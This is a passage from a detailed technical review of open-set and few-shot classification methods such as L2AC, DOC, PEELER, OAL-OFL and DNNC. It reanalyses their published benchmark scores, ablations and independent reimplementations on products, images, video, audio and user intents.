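| DOC-Enc, fitted | 88.54 / 80.77 | 84.75 / 85.26 | 83.85 / 87.92 |
| DOC-Enc | 82.92 / 75.09 | 82.53 / 84.34 | 83.84 / 88.33 |
| DOC-CNN, fitted | 85.72 / 76.79 | 83.33 / 83.75 | 84.21 / 87.86 |
| DOC-CNN | 53.25 / 55.04 | 70.57 / 76.91 | 81.16 / 86.96 |
| DOC-LSTM | 57.87 / 57.60 | 69.49 / 75.68 | 77.74 / 84.48 |
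| Rejecting everything | 64.3 / 3.3 | 33.3 / 1.3 | 10.0 / 0.5 |

L2AC has the highest weighted F1 in every column, but its lead over the best version of DOC shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.8 and then to 0.5. On macro F1 with 75 known classes, the retrained DOC-Enc is ahead by 0.28. That gap is larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is just under 0.2 for both methods. But the runs differ only in their starting weights, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different 75 classes.

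The last row, for a program that rejects every product, does not come from Xu and colleagues but follows from the make-up of their test. With 25 known classes, the program has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1 on the rejection class:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.857

A program that rejects every input gets a weighted F1 of 0.75 × 0.857 = 0.643, because the rejection class carries three quarters of the weight and every known class scores zero. DOC-CNN and DOC-LSTM score below that with the plain cut-off, so those scores are a poor baseline for L2AC, and comparing 93 with 53 greatly exaggerates its advantage. With fitted thresholds, DOC-CNN gains 32 points and easily beats the program that rejects everything.

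### Where the advantage comes from

Because every category has the same number of test products, the two averages are enough to work out how each method does on rejection and on the known classes separately. With m known classes, let R be the F1 of the rejection class and K the mean F1 of the known ones. Then

weighted F1 = (m·K + (100 − m)·R) / 100

macro F1 = (m·K + R) / (m + 1)

Solving these for R and K gives the following figures, again in per cent.

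| Method | R / K, 25 known | R / K, 50 known | R / K, 75 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2AC | 95.4 / 86.1 | 87.0 / 86.0 | 74.0 / 88.2 |
| DOC-Enc, fitted | 91.3 / 80.4 | 84.2 / 85.3 | 71.0 / 88.1 |
| DOC-Enc | 85.7 / 74.7 | 80.6 / 84.4 | 69.6 / 88.6 |

With 75 known classes, the three methods are nearly equal on the known classes, and L2AC leads on rejection by 3 to 4 points. With 25 known classes, L2AC leads on both, but the two scores are connected because a novel product that DOC accepts as a kettle also lowers its precision on kettles. Novel products outnumber known ones three to one in this test, so L2AC's advantage is mainly in rejection. L2AC was trained to reject products from similar classes, whereas DOC was trained only on the classes it should accept.

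Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in L2AC's weighted F1, from 93 to 85, to the growing number of classes. Part of the fall comes from the changing mix of test products. As the known set grows, fewer test products are novel, so the same rate of false rejections lowers the precision of the rejection class more. The weighted F1 of the program that rejects everything drops from 64 to 10, even though its behaviour doesn't change.

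### Is it a fair contest?

Xu and colleagues call the comparison unfair to L2AC, because DOC trains on the classes it is tested on. But the comparison is also unfair to DOC-CNN, which learned from 2,500 product descriptions in the smallest setting, while L2AC's encoder learned from about 400,000. DOC-Enc removes this difference by using the same encoder as L2AC, so it is the version to compare with L2AC.

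Even with a shared encoder, the meta-classifier has an advantage over DOC because it is trained on another 90,000 labelled products from 900 categories. A developer with that data could give it to DOC as examples to reject, which might well close some of the gap on rejection. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test a DOC that starts from the trained encoder and continues to adjust it. They also didn't test the simple baseline of prototypes and a threshold, so their results don't show how much the meta-classifier adds to a good encoder.

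The encoder's training classes may also have overlapped with the test classes. Xu and colleagues state that the meta-training and validation classes are separate from the test classes, but they don't state this for the 1,000 classes that trained the encoder. The description of the split suggests that all three groups are separate, and the catalogue is large enough for this, with 2,598 classes for the 2,100 they needed. Any overlap would make some test classes less new than they seemed. DOC-Enc would have benefited too, so the overlap would distort L2AC's absolute scores more than its comparison with DOC-Enc.

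Avoiding retraining also saves less computation than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. Retraining DOC-Enc takes little compute because it means fitting a few layers to at most 7,500 stored vectors. L2AC, meanwhile, has to run its meta-classifier once per known class for every input. Xu and colleagues report no running times for either system. Avoiding retraining would matter more for a system with thousands of classes, or one whose operator has no way to train a model.

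### Which parts of L2AC matter

Xu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of L2AC one at a time. These are the weighted F1 scores:

| Version | 25 known | 50 known | 75 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2AC (k = 5, n = 9) | 93.07 | 86.50 | 84.68 |
| One neighbour, no vote | 91.10 | 84.91 | 81.41 |
| Three neighbours, fixed average | 91.54 | 84.57 | 80.18 |
| Difference of embeddings only | 92.37 | 85.61 | 83.18 |
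| Sum of embeddings only | 83.95 | 76.09 | 74.12 |
| 14 negative classes | 93.19 | 86.63 | 85.32 |
| 19 negative classes | 93.15 | 86.62 | 85.36 |

Using five neighbours and a learned vote instead of a single neighbour adds 1.6 to 3.3 points. With 75 known classes, L2AC keeps up with retraining only because of this gain, since the one-neighbour version scores 2.4 points below DOC-Enc.

Averaging three neighbours by a fixed rule is no better than using one, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence for learned voting. But the two versions they compare also differ in how the matching network was trained. The fixed-average version reuses a network trained on single neighbours, while the full version trains the network and the vote together on five. A fixed average might do better with a network trained for it.

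Dropping the sum of the embeddings costs 0.7 to 1.5 points, and dropping the difference costs about 10.

Raising the number of negative classes from 9 to 14 makes little difference with 25 or 50 known classes, but with 75 it adds 0.64 points, bringing macro F1 to 88.72, above DOC-Enc's 88.33. Xu and colleagues chose 9 partly to save training time and because their validation test, which used 50 known classes, showed little benefit from more. The one column in which retraining wins therefore depends on this setting, so the two methods are better described as about level.

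### Tests by other researchers

No group outside the original one appears to have repeated the comparison with DOC. Qin and colleagues came closest with their test on news texts, but Bing Liu is an author of both that paper and the original. Researchers have adapted DOC to graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. *POWN* (2024) mentions a version that adjusts the training loss for classes of very unequal size. Two independent projects rebuilt L2AC for images, but neither included a retrained classifier, so their results are evidence about whether the method works at all, not whether it can replace retraining.

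The more thorough of the two is *Handling the unknown* (ter Kuile, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology on robots that meet unfamiliar objects. Ter Kuile connected L2AC to encoders trained on ImageNet and developed a variant called L2AIC (Learning to Accept Image Classes). One of its several designs combines the votes with ordinary layers instead of a small LSTM, and another compresses the embeddings before comparing them. The tests used two collections of small images, CIFAR-100 (15 known and 10 novel classes) and TinyImageNet (40 of each). In the results below, meta-training did not include the known classes.

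| Images | System and encoder | Novel images accepted | Known images rejected or misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | L2AC, EfficientNet | 58% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2AC, ResNet152 | 43% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2AIC without LSTM, EfficientNet | 20% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2AIC with compression, ResNet152 | 53% | 22% |
| TinyImageNet | L2AC, EfficientNet | 48% | 29% |
| TinyImageNet | L2AC, ResNet152 | 56% | 29% |
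| TinyImageNet | L2AIC without LSTM, EfficientNet | 12% | 55% |
| TinyImageNet | L2AIC with compression, ResNet152 | 47% | 29% |

L2AC accepted around half of the novel images, which is far worse than on Amazon. Xu and colleagues don't give a false acceptance rate, but their scores set a limit on it. Suppose L2AC accepts a share a of the novel products. Its rejection F1 is highest if it never rejects a known product, and in that case

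R = 2(1 − a) / (2 − a)

With 50 known and 50 novel classes, R is 0.870, so a is at most 0.23. The rate was at least twice as high on TinyImageNet, where the test was also split evenly between known and novel classes.

The difference could be due to the small images or the small number of classes. The images were only 32 or 64 pixels across, and the two collections have 100 and 200 classes to divide between training and testing, whereas Xu and colleagues had 900 for meta-training alone. The encoder's unfamiliarity with the new classes can't explain the difference, at least on TinyImageNet. Those classes all belong to ImageNet, so the encoder had already learned to recognize them, and L2AC still accepted about half of the novel images.

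ter Kuile also measured what happens when the known classes are the meta-training classes themselves. With EfficientNet, L2AC then accepted 30% of the novel images on CIFAR-100 instead of 58%, and 41% instead of 48% on TinyImageNet. So some of what the meta-classifier learned about rejection applied only to the classes it had trained on.

The thesis includes something close to the simple baseline missing from the Amazon experiment. One design of L2AIC replaces the matching network with plain cosine similarity and keeps the learned vote. When the 40 known TinyImageNet classes are new to it, its error rates on novel and known images add up to 0.81 with ResNet152, 0.89 with ResNet50 and 0.96 with EfficientNet. Rejecting every image would give a total of 1. The default design, which learns the comparison, has totals of 0.70, 0.84 and 0.77, so learning to compare helps, though only a little with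 ResNet50.

On the Amazon product descriptions, using only the difference of the embeddings had done little harm, but here it raised the total above 1.2 with all three encoders. Ter Kuile attributes this to overfitting. Performance on the validation classes began to fall after a few epochs, so the procedure kept a model that had hardly been trained.

In the last part of the thesis, ter Kuile added a class the way a robot might. He scanned a teapot with a depth camera, built a 3D model of it, and rendered 450 artificial pictures from the model to use as stored examples. He had started with six objects, but the software failed to reconstruct two and couldn't separate three others from the table. The system already had 70 known classes, all new to the meta-classifier. Before the teapot was added, the design with compressed embeddings wrongly accepted 35% of its photographs as other classes.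 After the design received close-up artificial pictures, it failed to recognize the teapot in 8% of the photographs. With real photographs as examples, this fell to 5%. False acceptance of other novel images barely changed, from 45.8% to 46.1%.

This directly demonstrates adding a class without retraining, but the system had mostly learned one particular teapot. When ter Kuile tested it on TinyImageNet's assorted teapots, it missed 71% of them when the stored examples were close-up artificial pictures and 66% when they were photographs. Storing assorted teapots instead reduced that to 2%. The design without an LSTM could hardly learn the class at all, missing at least 92% of the photographs of the scanned teapot whichever examples it was given. Its low false acceptance rate makes it look much safer in the table, but the rate is low because the design tends to reject any input, whether it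 belongs to a newly added class or a novel one.

Mojžíšek and Hůla of the University of Ostrava built the second independent version, described in *Image Classifier with Dynamic Set of Known Classes* (2022). They replaced the voting LSTM with a transformer, which compares all the neighbours with one another, and tested the system on photographs of birds. They trained both the encoder and the meta-classifier on the 69 species in the initial known set, so only the ten species they added later were new to the system.

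At the usual threshold of 0.5, their system labelled 93% of the known birds correctly and accepted 35% of the novel ones as known. After the ten species were added, it labelled 79% of their pictures correctly, and its accuracy on the original species fell to 90%.

Mojžíšek and Hůla then trained the encoder and the meta-classifier together rather than separately. At a threshold of 0.5, this system accepted every novel bird. They conclude that separate training is better for rejection and joint training for recognizing birds, but in their results most of the difference in rejection seems to come from the 0.5 threshold. With the threshold at 0.999, the jointly trained system labelled 94% of the known birds correctly and accepted 35% of the novel ones, practically the same as the separately trained system at 0.5. After the ten species were added, it labelled 88% of their pictures correctly, compared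 with 79% for the separately trained system. On these birds, joint training improved recognition of added classes without increasing false acceptance, provided the threshold was adjusted.

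## How few examples can a new class have?

L2AC stored 100 examples of each class in the Amazon experiment, but many operators have far fewer. A hospital may have three scans of a rare disease, and someone teaching a robot to recognize a new object may show the object only once. Few-shot open-set recognition is the study of systems that have one to five examples of each known class and must also reject novel inputs.

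Most of these studies use miniImageNet, which has 100 classes with 600 small photographs each. Researchers train the system on 64 classes, tune it on 16 and test it on the remaining 20. Each test task draws ten of those 20 classes, five treated as known and five as novel, and gives the system one or five stored examples of each known class. The system then receives 15 other photographs from each of the ten classes, so half of the 150 inputs are novel. Researchers average two scores over 600 tasks. Accuracy is the share of the 75 known inputs that the system would assign to the right class if it could not reject any input, so chance is 20%. The other score is AUROC, given here as a percentage, for which chance is 50%.

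### Prototypical networks and PEELER

Most methods in this field build on prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017. A prototypical network turns an input's distances from the class prototypes into probabilities with softmax:

p(k | x) = exp(−d(z, μₖ)) / Σᵢ exp(−d(z, μᵢ))

Here z is the input's embedding, μₖ is the prototype of class k, and d is usually the squared straight-line distance. Training adjusts the encoder over thousands of episodes so that inputs land near their own class's prototype.

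In ordinary training episodes every input belongs to a known class, so the encoder isn't trained on novel ones. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, added novel inputs to training in a method called PEELER. Each episode draws ten classes. Five supply stored examples and serve as known classes, while the other five supply only test inputs and serve as novel classes. The roles change between episodes, so the encoder can't learn that any particular class is always novel.

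The two kinds of input contribute different terms to the loss:

L = Σ over known inputs of −log p(y | x) + λ · Σ over novel inputs of Σₖ p(k | x) log p(k | x)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. The second is the negative entropy, weighted by λ. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If a novel input gets a probability of 0.2 for each of five classes, the inner sum is −1.61. If it gets 0.96 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the sum is −0.22. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the probabilities of novel inputs towards an even spread. In use, PEELER rejects an input whose highest probability is low.

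Softmax gives every class the same probability when an input is equally far from all the prototypes, whether that distance is large or small. The entropy term therefore doesn't directly push novel inputs away from the known classes.

PEELER also changes the distance. A prototypical network treats every class as a ball of the same size, as Nearest Non-Outlier did. This can work well for classification and badly for rejection. Suppose that an embedding has only one coordinate. Kettles have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while gifts, a more varied class, have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. The halfway point, 6, is 12 standard deviations from the kettles' mean and 3 from the gifts' mean, so the nearest prototype is almost always the right one. Now three products arrive:

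| Product | Position | Distance from nearest prototype | The same distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unusual gift | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Novel product | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The novel product is closer to a prototype than the unusual gift is, so any single radius that accepts the gift also accepts the novel product. The novel product is 6 standard deviations from the kettles and 4.5 from the gifts. A limit of 3 standard deviations rejects it and accepts both known products.

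The Mahalanobis distance makes this correction. PEELER uses a version with a separate variance for each class k and each coordinate j:

dₖ(z) = Σⱼ (zⱼ − μₖⱼ)² / σ²ₖⱼ

Within a class, the variance can also differ from one coordinate to another. If kettles vary widely on one coordinate and hardly at all on another, a gap of the same size counts for more on the second. A single example isn't enough to measure a class's spread, so PEELER trains a second network to predict 1/σ² for each coordinate from each stored example, and averages the predictions over the examples of the class.

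### What PEELER achieved

With one example per class, PEELER reached an accuracy of 58.31% and an AUROC of 61.66%. With five, it reached 75.08% and 69.85%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that PEELER was better at classifying inputs from known classes than at detecting novel ones. With one example, its accuracy was about 48% of the way from chance to perfect, while its AUROC was only 23% of the way. With five examples, the figures were 69% and 40%.

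A plain prototypical network in the same experiment had AUROCs of 58.94% and 66.00%, so PEELER's two changes together added about three and four points. The Mahalanobis distance alone barely changed rejection (58.66% and 66.50%). It helped only with the entropy term, perhaps because the second network can learn which spreads are useful only if its training includes novel inputs.

Liu and colleagues also trained PEELER on 600 photographs of each of 64 classes and used those same classes as the known set, which gave an AUROC of 82.12%. The two tests differ in more than the number of examples, because in this one the encoder had trained on the known classes.

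In a smaller application, PEELER was used to find the frames of a video in which a particular object was missing. The known set was a single class, represented by one to three frames that showed the object. PEELER misclassified an average of 5.9 frames per category with one stored frame, 3.1 with two and 1.4 with three. Frames of one object in one video resemble each other far more than photographs of different kettles do, so two or three examples are more useful here than they would be for most classes.

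When Liu and colleagues used ten known classes instead of five, with one example each, accuracy fell to 41.90%, but AUROC rose from 61.66% to 74.97%. Doubling the number of classes improved rejection more than increasing the examples per class from one to five. The improvement is surprising because a novel input has more chances to resemble one of ten classes than one of five. Liu and colleagues conclude that tasks with more diverse classes are more robust to novel inputs.

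The rise can't be due to PEELER's own changes, because the plain prototypical network improved just as much, from 58.94% to 71.32%. Softmax may explain it. An input gets a high probability only if it is much closer to one prototype than to all the others, and this is harder with nine other prototypes than with four. If so, a system that judges each class separately, as L2AC does, wouldn't benefit. The training episodes may also have contributed, since they appear to have grown to ten known classes too. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it is weak evidence that having more known classes makes rejection easier.

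### Four later ideas

Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, found that when some classes stand in for novel ones during training, the results depend heavily on which classes are chosen. They therefore looked for a method that needs no stand-ins. Their method, SnaTCHer, uses a network that adjusts all the prototypes of a task together to make the classes easier to tell apart. For each input, SnaTCHer finds the most likely class and replaces that class's prototype with the input's embedding. It then runs the network on both the original set and the altered set and adds up the distances between corresponding outputs. The outputs hardly change if the input belongs to the class, but otherwise they tend to shift, including those for the other classes. SnaTCHer rejects the input when the total distance exceeds a threshold.

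A rejection threshold that suits five unrelated kinds of object may be wrong for five similar kinds of bird. *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces TANE, a method whose threshold adapts to the task and the input. A network takes the prototypes of the known classes and produces an extra prototype for "none of these". TANE rejects an input that is more similar to this extra prototype than to any known class's prototype, so the similarity to the extra prototype serves as the threshold. For training, Huang and colleagues sample tasks in pairs and use each task's known classes as the other's novel classes.

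A third approach replaces the softmax probability with an energy score. In its usual form, the energy is the negative logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

An input with class scores of 9, 6 and 6 and another with scores of 3, 0 and 0 both have a top softmax probability of 0.91. Their energies are −9.1 and −3.1, so the second input, which matches every class less well, has the higher energy and looks more novel. GEL (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses energy to detect novel inputs by comparing the input with each class as a whole and also comparing local regions of the image. It is trained to assign high energy to inputs from novel classes.

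The fourth idea is to train again on the new classes. *Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes OAL-OFL, which has two stages. The first, meta-learning, produces an encoder and a single "novel" prototype that all tasks share. Part of this stage hides the prototype of an input's true class and trains the network to classify the input as novel. The second stage starts when the known classes arrive. It fine-tunes the encoder and all the prototypes for 300 steps on the stored examples, with photographs from the original training classes as novel inputs. A lighter version needs no old photographs. It treats one of the known classes as novel at each step and keeps the "novel" prototype fixed.

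The first stage is essential for rejection. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes, ordinary fine-tuning on five examples of each known class was about as accurate as OAL-OFL (86.78% versus 86.75%), but its AUROC was only 61.85%, compared with 83.36% for OAL-OFL.

Editing the list affects these methods differently. SnaTCHer and TANE need no training, but their decisions depend on all the prototypes together, so a new class can make them reject an input they used to accept. L2AC avoids this by judging each class separately. OAL-OFL must repeat its second stage for each new known set. That takes only 1.5% as many steps as the first stage, but it changes the encoder, so the system must also re-embed its stored examples.

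### The scores so far

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the highest AUROC on miniImageNet in *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment*. Their method, HDFA, places embeddings in a hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits categories that branch like a tree. During training, HDFA generates artificial embeddings for both known and novel classes, which keeps the known classes from taking up all the space.

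The table gives accuracy first and AUROC second, in per cent. SnaTCHer has three versions, and the one shown has the highest accuracy.

| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, softmax score | 64.01 / 51.81 | 80.09 / 60.39 |
| PEELER, original encoder | 58.31 / 61.66 | 75.08 / 69.85 |
| PEELER, stronger encoder | 65.86 / 60.57 | 80.61 / 67.35 |
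| SnaTCHer | 67.60 / 69.40 | 82.36 / 76.15 |
| TANE | 67.64 / 71.35 | 82.31 / 79.85 |
| GEL | 68.26 / 73.70 | 83.05 / 82.29 |
| OAL-OFL | 69.78 / 73.88 | 85.49 / 83.13 |
| HDFA | 70.52 / 76.53 | 82.91 / 84.59 |

OAL-OFL is still the most accurate method with five examples, by 2.6 points over HDFA. There appears to be no 2026 result for this version of the test. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, a 2026 paper, used miniImageNet without novel inputs. It reran the original prototypical network and got accuracies of 48.28% and 66.12%, slightly below the 2017 figures, while its own best encoder reached 52.81% and 69.45%. The prototypical network in the table's first row scores about 15 points higher than the rerun, probably mostly because its encoder is larger and pretrained.

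When Jeong and colleagues reran PEELER with the stronger encoder, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.5 points, but AUROC for rejecting novel inputs fell slightly. In Chen and colleagues' aircraft experiment, a stronger encoder also improved recognition of known classes without making rejection safer.

The first row greatly understates how well the simplest method can reject novel inputs, because it measures novelty by the highest softmax probability. Jeong and colleagues tested a plain prototypical network on tieredImageNet and measured novelty by the distance to the nearest prototype instead. AUROC rose from 60.73% to 72.40% with one example and from 64.96% to 79.22% with five. OAL-OFL, a much more elaborate method, has the best figures on that benchmark in Kim and colleagues' comparison, at 75.88% and 83.36%. Prototypes with a distance threshold, the baseline missing from the Amazon experiment,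 come within about four points of it.

In the same table, going from one example per class to five adds 12 to 17 points of accuracy and 7 to 10 points of AUROC. PEELER with five examples classifies better than HDFA with one (75.08% accuracy against 70.52%) but is worse at rejecting novel inputs (69.85% AUROC against 76.53%). An operator who wants fewer misidentifications may therefore gain more from four extra photographs per class than from a newer method, but the choice of method matters more for reducing false acceptances.

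### Choosing a threshold

Kim and colleagues also measured how often OAL-OFL and SnaTCHer correctly decided whether an input was known or novel, using tieredImageNet with five examples per class. Half of the inputs were novel, so chance was 50%. OAL-OFL, which rejects an input if "novel" is its most probable class, was right 74.91% of the time. Two versions of SnaTCHer, with a threshold based on the distances among the prototypes, were right 70.82% and 55.44% of the time. The less accurate version had the higher AUROC, 82.02% against 80.81%, so its novelty scores ranked the inputs slightly better, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

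Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in their test by treating the 75 inputs with the highest novelty scores as novel. An operator can't do this because nobody knows how many of the next 150 inputs will be novel.

### Video and sound

*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) compared several rejection methods on videos of human actions. It used five datasets, with five known actions per task and one or five example videos of each action. The simplest method measured an input's familiarity by its best raw class score. A second added an entropy term much like PEELER's, and a third learned one "none of these" prototype for all tasks. The fourth, FR-Disc, trained a small network to judge whether an input was known or novel using only the difference between the input's features and those of the most similar known class.

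FR-Disc is close to L2AC's meta-classifier, which also relies mainly on the difference between embeddings, as its ablations showed. It gave the best AUROC on all five datasets with SAFSAR, the stronger of the two video models in the study:

| Dataset | Best raw score, 1 / 5 examples | Shared "none of these" prototype, 1 / 5 examples | FR-Disc, 1 / 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 (dives) | 68.48 / 71.49 | 70.18 / 75.82 | 71.28 / 76.55 |
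| SSv2 (handling objects) | 70.39 / 77.05 | 69.20 / 77.62 | 72.18 / 81.56 |
| NTURGBD (two-person actions) | 87.76 / 91.44 | 89.30 / 89.37 | 89.78 / 94.31 |
| HMDB51 (various actions) | 70.76 / 81.79 | 68.99 / 76.45 | 77.48 / 87.94 |
| UCF101 (various actions) | 94.55 / 98.03 | 75.15 / 81.91 | 95.19 / 98.89 |

The shared prototype helped on the dives but lowered AUROC by 16 to 19 points on UCF101. Berti and colleagues noticed that the model quickly reached 100% accuracy on the UCF101 training actions, and they suspect that the prototype memorised what "none of these" looked like in the training videos. A shortage of training classes can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of prototype worked in the first stage of OAL-OFL with 64 training classes, fewer than the 70 used for UCF101.

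Results varied much more between datasets than between the two better methods. With one example, FR-Disc's AUROC was 95% on UCF101 and 71% on the dives, whose classes differ in details of movement. A high AUROC again did not ensure accurate decisions at a fixed threshold. With STRM, the other video model, FR-Disc had an AUROC of 93.60% on UCF101, but at a threshold of 0.5 it correctly judged only 63.47% of the inputs as known or novel.

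Berti and colleagues also found that accuracy and rejection were correlated across the five datasets, at 0.97 or more for SAFSAR and 0.84 for STRM. They infer that better training on known classes also improves rejection. But the correlation may only exist because some datasets are easier for both tasks. On a fixed dataset, changing the method can raise accuracy while rejection stays the same or gets worse, as happened in the PEELER rerun and with ordinary fine-tuning.

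*Few-Shot Open-Set Audio Classification Using Attention Information-Fused Prototypes* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) generates a prototype for novel classes and gives more weight to the most representative parts of the stored examples. It also mixes information from the input into the prototypes of the known classes, so these prototypes change with each input. It reports better accuracy and AUROC than earlier methods on three datasets, with statistically significant gains over most of those methods. *Few-shot Class-incremental Audio Classification* (2023) had assembled datasets with the same names from collections of read speech, musical notes and everyday sounds.

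### Does the comparison carry over to new classes?

All these methods except OAL-OFL compare new classes using a fixed encoder trained on other classes. Zeng (2025), in *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination*, objects that such a comparison may fit the training classes too closely. For example, an encoder trained to sort fruit by kind places red apples near green apples and far from red strawberries. If the new classes are colours, it will group the wrong fruit together, and a few stored examples can't correct that.

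Zeng's remedy is to build each classifier from a shared set of components, such as one that responds to colour and one that responds to shape, and to adjust their weights for each task. On miniImageNet, this improved accuracy over FEAT, an earlier method, by only 0.14 points with one example and 0.42 with five. The training and test classes in miniImageNet are all ordinary kinds of object, so the basis of classification never changes. The small gain therefore doesn't refute the objection.

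Tests on a different subject from the training data are more informative. Kim and colleagues trained OAL-OFL on tieredImageNet and tested it on photographs of birds, with some species known and others novel. With five examples per class, accuracy was 81.1% and AUROC 73.0%, compared with 86.75% and 83.36% on tieredImageNet's own test classes. AUROC fell more than accuracy, even though OAL-OFL had fine-tuned its encoder on the stored examples. When the known classes were ordinary objects and only the novel ones were birds, AUROC rose to 92.4%. The comparison learned on tieredImageNet therefore works well for separating birds from ordinary objects, but much less well for separating an unfamiliar bird species from five known ones.

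In the reverse case, with birds known and ordinary objects novel, SnaTCHer's AUROC with one example per class is about 64% in Jeong and colleagues' paper but 98.6% in Kim and colleagues'. These figures conflict, so neither is safe to rely on.

### Are five classes enough for a test?

A shop or a voice assistant has hundreds of classes, not five. Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *Scaling Few-Shot Learning for the Open World*, measured how accuracy changes as the list grows. They took an encoder pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested it on up to 2,560 others at a time. There were no novel inputs, so the test covers classification only. These are the accuracies of a prototypical network, in per cent:

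| Known classes | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example each | 86.21 | 70.74 | 52.43 | 35.86 | 22.68 | 17.56 |
| Five examples each | 95.30 | 86.75 | 74.08 | 58.60 | 42.85 | 35.69 |

On this data, storing five examples per class instead of one allows eight times as many classes (2,560 instead of 320) at about the same accuracy. But a system that is right 95% of the time in a five-class test is right only 74% of the time with 80 classes.

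The objection is therefore correct about the level of the scores, but it is weaker as a criticism of small training episodes. Lin and colleagues trained on episodes of five classes and tested on 2,560 classes. With five examples per class, accuracy was 35.43%, almost the same as the 35.69% they got by training on episodes as large as the test. The large episodes took over a hundred hours of computation, and the small ones took about half an hour. Training in episodes made little difference here, since a nearest-prototype method that used the pretrained encoder without episodes reached 35.11%.

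Tests with few classes can also show which method is better. Lin and colleagues compared methods using five examples per class, and the methods that differed at five classes ranked in the same order at 2,560. The best of them fine-tunes the encoder on the stored examples and arranges the classes in a hierarchy by similarity. Its lead over the prototypical network shrank from 2.3 points at five classes to 1.6 at 2,560. Lin and colleagues didn't test rejection, so it is unknown whether the methods would keep their order on that task.

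Shi, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoConNet*, included novel classes in a large test. Their known set had 374 classes of dogs, other animals, food and objects, with four training images each. They chose the four by clustering all the images of a class and taking one near the centre of each cluster, which requires having many more images to choose from. The best version of their system was right on 83.62% of images from the known classes, and on 81.43% in a second test that also included 29 novel classes of car. The same pretrained network without their additions dropped from 76.72% to 51.44%.

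These figures don't measure the false acceptance rate. When ProtoConNet classifies an image as novel, it passes the image to CLIP, a large pretrained model, to name the class, and the score counts correct names rather than correct rejections. The novel classes also came from a separate dataset of cars, which makes them easier to detect than an unfamiliar breed of dog would be.

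## Can large pretrained models replace the trained meta-classifier?

L2AC learned to compare products from 900 categories. Large pretrained models have been trained on much of the public internet, which includes many kinds of products, so one of them might be able to make these comparisons without any meta-training classes. These models are often very good at sorting inputs into known classes but less reliable at rejecting novel inputs, and most methods that improve rejection require some training on the known classes.

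### Reading the input and an example together

The closest relative of L2AC for text is discriminative nearest neighbour classification (DNNC), introduced in *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020). It works out what the user of an assistant wants, such as transferring money or checking when a bill is due. Like Qin and colleagues' PM-Net, DNNC reads the input u and a stored example e together instead of comparing their embeddings, but it does so with a larger, pretrained language model called RoBERTa. RoBERTa returns a vector h, and a final layer turns it into a score:

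h = RoBERTa(u, e)

S(u, e) = σ(W · h + b)

DNNC finds the single stored example with the highest score, without taking a vote among several examples. If that score is above a threshold, DNNC gives the input the example's class; otherwise it rejects the input.

Before RoBERTa is given any requests, it is trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "I want to go back to Marguerite" does not imply "I never want to return to Marguerite", although the two share most of their words. Requests with different intents can also use similar words, such as asking when a bill is due and asking how much it is. With five examples per class, this initial training raised accuracy on banking requests from 83.4% to 88.6%.

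The drawback is that each decision takes a lot of computation. With N classes and K examples of each, the model has to process N × K pairs. For 150 intents and ten examples of each, that is 1,500 pairs, which took 1.5 seconds per request on one GPU. The faster version first uses embeddings to retrieve the 20 nearest examples and processes only those. It took 41 milliseconds, and the number of pairs stays at 20 however many intents or examples are added. L2AC's ranker also narrows down the examples first, but it retrieves some from every class.

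The main test used CLINC150, a collection of requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. Accuracy here is the share of known requests that the system accepts and labels correctly. The two columns give percentages for five and ten examples per class.

| Method | Accuracy, 5 / 10 examples | Novel requests rejected, 5 / 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 77.7 / 83.2 | 91.9 / 92.9 |
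| Nearest example, encoder not trained on these intents | 54.2 / 50.7 | 87.5 / 95.1 |
| Nearest example, encoder trained on these intents | 78.7 / 86.9 | 86.8 / 82.3 |
| DNNC, 20 retrieved examples | 84.5 / 91.2 | 90.6 / 85.1 |
| DNNC, all examples | 84.9 / 91.6 | 90.1 / 83.0 |

A softmax classifier trained on all 100 available examples per intent scored 92.9% and 90.2%, so DNNC nearly matched its accuracy with a tenth of the data. But going from five examples to ten raised DNNC's false acceptance rate from 9.9% to 17%. DNNC's developers observe that the model grows more confident with more examples. The number of comparisons also doubles, which gives a novel request more chances to be matched by mistake. The developers chose each threshold on separate data to maximize the sum of the two percentages. On the test requests, that sum is 174.6 for DNNC with ten examples and 176.1 for the softmax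 classifier. DNNC's advantage at ten examples therefore depends on how much an operator values accuracy over rejection.

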